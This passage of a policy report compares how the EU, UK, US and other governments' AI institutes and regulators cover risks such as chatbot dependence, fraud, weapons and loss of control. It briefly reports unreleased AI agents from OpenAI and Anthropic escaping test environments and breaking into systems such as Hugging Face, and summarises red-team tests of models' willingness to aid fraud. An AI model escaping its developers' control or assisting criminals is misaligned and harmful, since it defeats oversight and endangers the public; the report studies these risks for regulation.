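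The EU, like Biden, starts with computing power when deciding which models to cover. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold, and some models in use in 2024 already exceeded it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It may argue that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but good safeguards do not exempt it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable or influential.

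Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a developer must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

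The four compulsory subjects closely match what the UK institute studies. Discrimination can be covered as a threat to fundamental rights, but a developer can more easily argue that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. So even under the broadest law in this comparison, developers are more likely to have to test their models for weapons and cyberattack risks than for bias.

### What the office has done since August 2026

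On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models for testing and order them to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Officials prefer to start with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues and use these powers if talking isn't enough.

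The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A British or American tester might have asked much the same questions, except those about copyright, but a company could have declined to answer them.

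The hardest case so far concerns loss of control, and covers Claude's break-ins and one by an OpenAI agent, which escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

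Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during testing. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research before they go on the market. But the Act also makes developers assess risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission treats every version a developer makes from the same large training run as one model, so the exemption would be difficult to claim if an escaped agent was running on a version of a model already on sale. The lawyers have a much better argument if the model was wholly new.

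The dispute matters for the AI Office's remit because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone sells it. The UK institute can study an unsold model whenever the developer agrees to share it, but the AI Office may have to prove in court that the law applies.

The office may also be understaffed. Its more than 125 staff are spread over six units, including ones for robotics, health and innovation, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

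### Bans, high-risk systems and national authorities

The Act deals with most everyday harms through rules on how people use AI. Some uses are illegal throughout the EU. With certain exceptions, the bans include:

- scoring people on their social behaviour;
- predicting from a person's profile alone that he or she will commit a crime;
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
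- reading the emotions of employees or pupils;
- using biometric data to infer someone's politics or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition by police in public places.

In July 2026, EU legislators extended the EU's AI rules to systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images because the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. A tester can check whether a general generator meets this condition with a set of prompts.

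The Act's bans on police uses go further than anything in the remit of the British or American institute, but they do not resolve the question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk", including many in hiring, education, border control and policing. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A job applicant rejected by a biased program in 2026 can still rely on older equality and data protection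 law, but not yet on this part of the AI Act.

The same amendment widens an exception for bias checks, under strict conditions. To find out whether a program treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Kyle's objection to such work does not arise here, because engineers only measure discrimination that legislators have defined as unlawful.

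Which body enforces the EU's AI Act depends on who built the product and where it is used. The AI Office is generally responsible for a chatbot if the company that made it also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. If another company builds a hiring program on the same model, a national authority handles it. The EU's data protection supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

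This arrangement has the same weakness that critics see in the British one, because a harm can be on a body's list without anyone acting on it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement a year after the first bans took effect, and responsibility was "highly scattered".

### Wider lists without powers

India provides the clearest contrast with Kyle's decision. Its IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, two weeks before he renamed the British one. Universities and companies that join the institute take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Later that year, the government selected five projects on deepfake detection, forensic analysis, evaluation tools for generative AI, and bias in AI models (Press Information Bureau, 2025). India researches deepfakes even though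 its rules already make social media platforms remove them promptly, along with misinformation.

Fraud is one of the main reasons Canada has an institute. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute names impersonation and fraud alongside systems that may "hinder human oversight". *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Khan, 2024) reports that ministers also mentioned disinformation and election interference at its launch. The institute's initial budget was C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is roughly a tenth of the UK institute's budget per year, so Canada may well do less work on each subject, even though its list is longer.

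Japan's institute can cover a wide range of topics for a different reason. It writes guides that companies use to test their own products, and adding fairness or privacy to a guide costs far less than hiring a laboratory team to study it. The institute is "not an R&D organization" and sets its scope flexibly (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). In July 2026 it updated the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) to cover AI agents.

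South Korea's institute has a basis in law, which the US institute still lacks. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute to research safety risks and puts separate duties on companies whose AI affects areas such as public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, insisted that it was not a regulator and promised to help Korean companies reduce risks that hurt their competitiveness abroad (Asia Business Daily, *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*). The US think tank ITIF wants the law to go further, with the institute testing systems already in use in high-impact sectors and publishing the results (*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, 2025).

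Australia has come closest to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted for Britain. Its AI Safety Institute is to test applications as well as models, and to help regulators respond to harms. The government also expected it to advise on gaps in legislation, according to Information Age, a technology magazine. Regulators keep their existing roles. The Treasury found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects other buyers, according to *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre for the study of automated decisions, called the institute's remit "significant" and pointed to scams, "nudify" apps and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. It is too early to tell how much of this the institute can handle.

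### What the institutes tested together

In November 2024, institutes and offices from ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute, and India was not a founding member.

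In a modest first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 model questions on academic subjects, checked whether it made up facts missing from a text it had been given, and tried it in several languages. They mainly wanted to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same model.

Singapore, whose institute is based at a university, then led tests in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers checked whether models would help with crimes or reveal private information, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed. A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive data, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

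Language was a sensible place to start because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu, every member can contribute speakers, and nobody has to share secrets. None of these three exercises covered chemical or biological weapons, although both are central to British and American testing. Governments probably prefer to compare results on these weapons with one or two close allies. The members could agree on fraud and privacy, which are not among the US institute's tasks.

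In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) linked the network's new name to an emphasis on testing methods. The name doesn't mention any harm, which suits a group whose members disagree about which harms to study but all need reliable measurements. The members continued to work on best practice for evaluations at a later meeting in Seoul (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

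### What might explain the differences

The host ministry explains very little of the difference in what these bodies cover, since most of them, including the British and American ones, sit in or under a department for technology, science, industry or commerce. Links with the armed forces do not determine coverage either. Japan's defence ministry is among the ministries behind its institute (Japan AI Safety Institute), yet the institute's guide still covers fairness.

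Officials' stated reasons are also a poor guide to what an institute covers. Canada's government justified its institute by the need for public trust in AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Kyle also appealed to trust when he defended a remit that excludes bias.

Existing regulators seem to affect who enforces the rules on AI more than what the technical body may study. Strong regulators could justify a narrow remit for an institute, because they already handle problems such as discrimination and fraud. The EU partly fits this pattern, since national authorities take most everyday uses of AI. But it still includes fundamental rights among the risks that developers must consider, even though it has some of the world's strictest privacy law. Australia relies on existing regulators and wants its institute to help them.

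The presence of leading AI developers is a more promising explanation. Most of them are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the US and UK governments could arrange to test new models for weapons risks before release. A country that mostly receives finished products has more reason to ask how they behave in its own languages, courts and schools. The EU has few leading developers, but it can use the law to get access, and its core list is close to the British one.

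But the United States and Britain also both founded their institutes before the others, have nuclear weapons, and have intelligence services that work closely together. India has nuclear weapons too but chose to fund work on bias, and Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance but did not copy the American list. With only eight bodies and at least this many possible causes, several explanations will fit by chance. The governments also watched one another, so their decisions are not independent observations.

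One country that studies bias is enough to show that Britain could have kept it in its institute's remit. Seeing how an institute responds when one circumstance changes would help explain why Britain dropped it. For example, Canada's institute might gain regular access to unreleased models and then drop fraud in favour of pathogens.

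## Mental health and consumer fraud: who acts in each country

British and American officials both defend their institutes' short lists of subjects by arguing that other bodies deal with the rest. Emotional dependence on chatbots and consumer fraud are good tests of that argument because both already hurt people and regulators can already fine companies. The UK institute studies both harms, but neither is among the US institute's six tasks, so in the United States consumer protection agencies, state governments and the courts deal with them.

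### How many people lean on chatbots

The UK institute surveyed 2,028 adults, chosen to match the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). If the sample is representative, about two million British adults do this daily. A separate survey of 2,000 adults by the Oxford Internet Institute found that a quarter of regular users of language models look to them for meaningful conversation.

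The 33% figure is a loose measure of dependence, since it includes anyone who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a bad day. Data on which products people used is more useful to a regulator. Of the people counted, 68% used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% used an app designed for companionship, so a law that covered only companion apps would miss most of the use.

The institute also studied what happens when people lose access to an AI companion. Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Its users' Reddit forum has about 2.5 million members, who normally write about 33 posts an hour. During one outage on 10 June, they wrote roughly a thousand an hour. Many posters described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities.

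Neither result shows that chatbots cause distress. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. We can't tell which from a single survey. The forum is even weaker evidence, because users complain when any popular service fails, and those who mind most are the ones who post. Before treating the surge as a sign of dependence, we would want to compare it with how players of an online game behave when its servers go down.

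### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

The institute's researchers knew this, and ran an experiment on the same 2,028 people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, by altering its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned the topic, either personal matters or British politics.

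People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and that gap widened over the month. The researchers were interested in this combination because people with an addiction can also keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants and estimated that one more person would develop it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if those people also talked about personal matters.

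Yet the warm versions had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing after a month. People who discussed personal matters finished in very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 of a standard deviation) than those who discussed politics. This difference may only reflect a benefit from talking about politics.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence about cause than the survey or the forum. It shows that a chatbot's manner can create attachment without any measurable benefit. It doesn't show that attachment made the average adult ill. It also provides little evidence about a depressed teenager who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night, which no ethics committee would let researchers assign a teenager to do.

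AI companions may also have benefits. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025), on young people in the UK, cites early research suggesting that companions offer low-cost emotional support and may relieve loneliness. Protective measures can also hurt users who are already attached. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists Character.AI's limits on romantic conversations with teenagers and OpenAI's practice of passing sensitive conversations to a different model among the events that disrupt relationships with AI companions. A regulator that orders a sudden change could cause some of the distress that the institute saw on the forum.

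### Why a security body studies attachment

AISI's Societal Resilience team works on emotional dependence, which seems out of place in an institute that ministers renamed to stress security and told to leave bias and free speech alone. In AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team says it gives priority to risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it can feasibly track and reduce. Its first four priorities were emotional dependence, fraud, overreliance on AI and market disorder.

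Dependence meets the first test fairly well. Kirk and her colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already close to the warmth level that produced the most attachment in the trial. This warmth is a property of the newest models, and the institute has people who know how to adjust it and measure the result, which a health regulator probably does not.

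This also bears on security, because the team worries that dependent users are easier to manipulate. In the trial, participants' comfort with telling the chatbot personal things averaged 68 out of 100, and was higher with the warm versions. Anyone who controlled such a chatbot, or stole its records, would know a good deal about its users and could use that to target them.

It is less clear whether the harm is serious enough. The trial found no harm on average, so the case depends on rarer and worse outcomes, such as the suicides over which families have sued chatbot companies. A small team can reasonably investigate those before anyone knows how common they are.

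### How much chatbots help fraudsters

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, examines how criminals could use chatbots for fraud. It covers impersonation of company bosses, identity theft and romance scams, which cost British victims £106 million a year. Most earlier tests put one question to a model and recorded whether it refused. A real fraudster would keep asking, so the researchers worked with police and policy experts to write conversations of twelve requests that followed each crime from planning to expansion. They wrote versions for an amateur, a lone criminal with technical skills and an organised group. The user stated the criminal purpose openly in half the conversations and disguised it in the rest.

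They tried these on 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Meta, including two "uncensored" ones that outsiders had retrained to remove the safeguards. That made 20,088 evaluations. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each reply on two six-point scales:

- Actionability is how ready the reply was for use in a crime. A refusal scored 1, material that a criminal could use immediately scored 4, and a tool that needed almost no human direction scored 6.
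- Information access is how far the reply went beyond an ordinary web search. A refusal scored 1 again, and the equivalent of basic search results scored 2.

| Share of replies | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 or 2, all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Scored 4 or more, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Scored 4 or more, uncensored models only | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Most replies were of little use to a fraudster. Disguising a request's purpose raised the average score by about one point on each scale, while the criminal's technical skill made almost no difference. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful, which suggests a developer's safeguards mattered more than the model's ability.

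The institute's summary claims more than these figures support. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* says the worst replies came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards. But the two uncensored models made up only about a fifteenth of the tests, and at a rate of 22.5% they would account for roughly a quarter of the replies that scored 4 or more on actionability. Ordinary open-weight models with weak safeguards may have produced some of the others, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm this. The summary also reports no trend with extended reasoning, whereas the paper found that more reasoning went with more help among the models that can reason at length.

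The researchers acknowledge that their study leaves out a lot. It covers only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake pictures and video. They made only basic attempts to get round safeguards, and they relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would turn up instead of having anyone search. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the reassuring result is more than a year behind the technology. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes plans to test sound, images, AI agents and consumer apps.

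Mai and her colleagues measured the help a model gives a criminal, and Kirk and her colleagues measured how a model affects a user. Neither team studied how a chatbot treats a user whom a criminal is deceiving, and this limitation matters more for deciding who should act.

### Who can act in the United States

The main federal body is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Biden's 2023 order could only encourage the FTC to act on AI. Under Trump, the agency has since used its powers.

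In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The questions also cover how the companies make money from users' attention, how they design characters and what they do with the contents of conversations (FTC, 2025). The agency used a power to carry out studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Companies must answer these orders, but the UK institute has no power to compel answers to its own questions.

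However, the FTC had still not published the study's report in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Miller and Swift that lawmakers needed evidence because the debate relied on anecdotes and a few well-known incidents. He also signalled that enforcement would start cautiously.

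The FTC moved faster on security incidents at AI companies. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Unlike the 2025 orders, these are a step towards possible litigation. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that they ask about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency also planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The incidents include the break-ins by unreleased models, so a consumer agency is now investigating what the UK institute would call loss of control, while its work on lonely users remains a study. In July the FTC also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI answers, in response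 to alleged political bias in chatbots (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026)).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has less power to punish companies than to question them. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's easiest way of getting refunds for consumers.

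State governments have done more about mental health. Legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). California had already passed SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users they know to be children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, considers this the law's most important feature for litigation. New York and Connecticut also have laws on companion chatbots.

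In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns that such laws could become a patchwork that is costly to obey and protects few children. She objects most to rules copied from social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her concern about cost is reasonable, but if several states tried different rules, researchers could also compare the results.

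States can act without a chatbot law. On the same day as the FTC's demands, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for younger users and would keep adding safeguards. Florida had sued in June, and there are dozens of private cases.

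According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), these suits rest on ordinary consumer protection law. Such law can be effective. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. So the claim that existing authorities can deal with everyday harms is partly true in the United States. But the states have not yet proved anything against OpenAI, and they acted only after people had been hurt. A court will also have to decide whether ChatGPT caused a particular person's delusion, and the US institute has done no research that would help.

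### Who can act in Britain

Britain has stronger regulators, but their powers are poorly suited to chatbots. The Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament wrote the Act for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share the chatbot's output or make characters for other users to talk to, and that it covers AI tools that search several websites. The Act as passed does not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one person and has none of these features.

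That gap arises because the danger on social media lies mostly in what other users post, while nobody posts anything in a conversation with a chatbot. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from the extremism research group ISD, calls what a chatbot offers "private, personal and sustained one-to-one engagement". In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. This would help with a chatbot that encourages suicide, since encouraging suicide is a crime. It would do little about a chatbot that flatters an isolated man until he stops seeing his friends, because flattery is legal and the Act gives adults little protection from legal content.

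Other British regulators each cover part of the problem:

- The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers, without going to court. It would need to show an unfair commercial practice, such as a false claim about safety or a trick to stop people cancelling.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device. A general assistant that millions of people use in the same way usually isn't, provided that its maker doesn't market it as one.
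- The Financial Conduct Authority regulates companies that provide financial services. A bank remains responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but it is less clear when a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about pensions is giving regulated advice.

Under the UK's medical rule, a company that tests its product on depressed patients and advertises the results has to meet strict standards, while one that avoids the subject of depression does not. The United States has much the same rule. Since most people who seek comfort from AI use general-purpose assistants, most of this use falls outside medical regulation in both countries.

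Britain does far more than the United States for victims of fraud. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud. American law mainly protects people from transfers that somebody else made without permission, so the bank usually owes nothing to a victim who was tricked into making the transfer.

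### One victim in two systems

Suppose Martin, a 58-year-old widower living alone in Leeds, starts talking to a general-purpose chatbot every evening. After some months he tells it he feels hopeless. It answers warmly, and he begins to turn down invitations from his sister. Then a criminal contacts him on a dating app, using another AI model to write her messages. When Martin asks his own chatbot whether she seems genuine, it tells him he deserves to be happy. He sends £12,000 to a British bank account and another £5,000 in cryptocurrency. The table shows who could act at each step, in Leeds and in an American city.

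| Step | Country | Who could study it | Who could investigate or fine | Who could compensate Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes dependent on the chatbot | UK | The UK institute | Competition and Markets Authority, if the company misled him | The company, if he wins in court |
| | US | FTC, though its current study is about minors | FTC or state attorney general, if the company misled him | The company, if he wins in court |
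| The criminal uses AI to write to him | UK | The UK institute | Police; Ofcom, if the dating app neglects its duties on fraud | No loss yet |
| | US | FTC, from fraud reports | Police, FBI, FTC | No loss yet |
| His chatbot reassures him | UK | The UK institute, but its two studies missed it | Nobody, unless the company made false claims | The company, in an untested claim |
| | US | FTC, if it widened its study | FTC or state attorney general, if the company made false claims | The company, in an untested claim |
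| He sends the money | UK | The payments regulator and police | Police; financial regulators, if a bank breaks the rules | The banks, for the £12,000 |
| | US | FTC, from fraud reports | Police, FBI, FTC | The criminal, if anyone catches her |

In Leeds, Martin would probably get his £12,000 back, normally within five working days. He probably would not recover the cryptocurrency, which the refund scheme does not cover. His bank could refuse the refund if he had been grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, unless his vulnerability had left him unable to protect himself. The bank therefore has to assess his distress when it decides on the refund, although no regulator had a clear duty to look at that distress while the chatbot was making it worse.

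In the United States, he would probably lose the whole sum, but he would have a better chance of taking action over the chatbot. In California, he could ask a court whether the chatbot should have directed him to a crisis service, provided it counted as a companion chatbot under SB 243. His state's attorney general might already be suing the developer. According to Mills, companies have settled five wrongful-death cases over companion chatbots. But people with claims against a bankrupt company may have to share what is left with its other creditors, and Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories are for sale in bankruptcy.

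Protection in both countries is weakest when Martin asks his chatbot for advice. The chatbot broke no criminal law, gave no financial advice and was not a medical device, and its maker had never promised that it would detect romance scams. Yet this was the last point at which a good answer would have saved all his money. Chatbots' answers in this situation would be easy to test. The UK institute already has experts who know how romance scams unfold, and they could write the victim's half of the conversation and count how often each model warns him.

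### Evidence that would settle the question

Much of the evidence on whether other bodies deal with these harms would be easy to collect. Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the medicines regulator, the FTC and the state attorneys general could each publish how many complaints about chatbots they receive and how many they close because the complaints fall outside their powers. If they turned away few, ministers would be right that an institute can safely leave these subjects to others. Many rejected complaints about dependent adults would show a gap, although that might be a reason to change the Online Safety Act more than the institute's remit.

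Fraud records need more detail about the use of AI. A British bank can refund a victim without learning whether the criminal used AI or whether the victim had asked a chatbot for advice. Asking both questions on the claim form would begin to show how much AI adds to losses. The answers would undercount criminals' use of AI, because victims may not know that they were writing to a machine, but victims do know whether they consulted a chatbot.

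The best evidence on mental health would come from the companies. OpenAI and its competitors regularly change how their chatbots behave. If they first introduced a break reminder or a less warm tone to a random half of adult users, researchers could compare the two groups' hours of use and ask volunteers from each about sleep and loneliness. This would include people who already use chatbots heavily, which the UK institute's trial could not safely make its participants do. The FTC can compel companies to report what such experiments have already found. The UK institute could design better experiments, but it can run them only if a company agrees.

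## Weapons and loss of control: what the two institutes test

Britain and the United States both have their institutes look for dangers from AI in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. A regulator can act on a chatbot after enough people complain, but governments want to find a threat such as biological weapons before it hurts anyone. The two countries differ, at least on paper, about AI systems that escape their operators' control.

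### Why both institutes test for weapons and hacking

Officials in both countries can justify covering these subjects on the grounds that some of the knowledge is classified, the harm could be enormous, and companies earn little by preventing it. These reasons apply more strongly to some of the subjects than to others.

Access to classified knowledge matters most in biology and chemistry, where a tester without it may not recognise a dangerous answer. It matters less for hacking, because universities and companies publish hacking tests and anyone can see whether a program got into the target computer. Governments still have some advantage there, because their intelligence agencies know which weaknesses foreign states are exploiting.

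The commercial argument depends on who gets hurt. A hospital that buys a model will notice if it misreads scans, and will find another supplier. But most victims of a pathogen would not be customers of the company whose chatbot helped somebody make it. The company also couldn't compensate them, since a pandemic can cost more than any company is worth. Developers have better commercial reasons to test for hacking, because their customers' networks are among the likely targets.

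Of the three areas, hacking therefore has the weakest case for government testing, yet it takes up much of both institutes' published work, probably in part because it is easy to measure. By May 2025 the AI Security Institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, with tasks up to roughly expert level. Automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model, so the institute also has cyber and AI specialists work with models by hand to find the most a model can do and the least human help it needs.

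These tests go out of date quickly. Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that frontier models could reliably handle longer and longer cyber tasks, with the maximum length doubling every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in a year. The newest models were ahead of the trend. AISI's first trends report had put the doubling time in some areas at eight months.

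Both institutes publish less about chemistry. In October 2026, though, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made through a partnership with the US institute. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing test questions in this field is difficult, because a question detailed enough to show that a model has dangerous knowledge may also give readers some of it.

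### Joint British and American tests

The two institutes agree enough about these risks to test models together. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the AI Security Institute published the o1 results that December. They tested software development partly because a model that is good at it might help build more capable models, which British ministers had classed as a loss-of-control risk. So the US institute was measuring an ability relevant to loss of control about six months before Howard Lutnick left that risk off its list of examples.

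The two institutes worked together again in July 2026, testing the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The timing mattered because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

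That finding is more credible for having a British co-author, since the US institute also has a duty to promote American technology.

Both institutes also help Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses in their systems, as UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. Nearly all the published joint work is about security, where the two remits overlap most.

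### The American taskforce

In Washington the knowledge needed for these tests is spread across several departments. To bring it together, the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, and it still chairs the group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members:

- the National Security Agency (NSA) and the AI office of the Department of Defense;
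- the Department of Energy, with ten of the laboratories it funds;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members contribute specialists and facilities, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises.

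NIST has not published a detailed division of labour, but the members' expertise suggests one. The health institutes know about pathogens, and CISA knows how an attack on a water company might unfold. The US institute contributes its knowledge of AI models and its agreements with the companies that make them. This lets it stay small, but its results depend on how much time other agencies will spare.

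Trump also gave the NSA a separate cyber testing job in June 2026. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding which models the scheme covers. The White House told officials to share the classified assessments with developers where appropriate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting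 pressure from officials.

### Who tests for nuclear weapons

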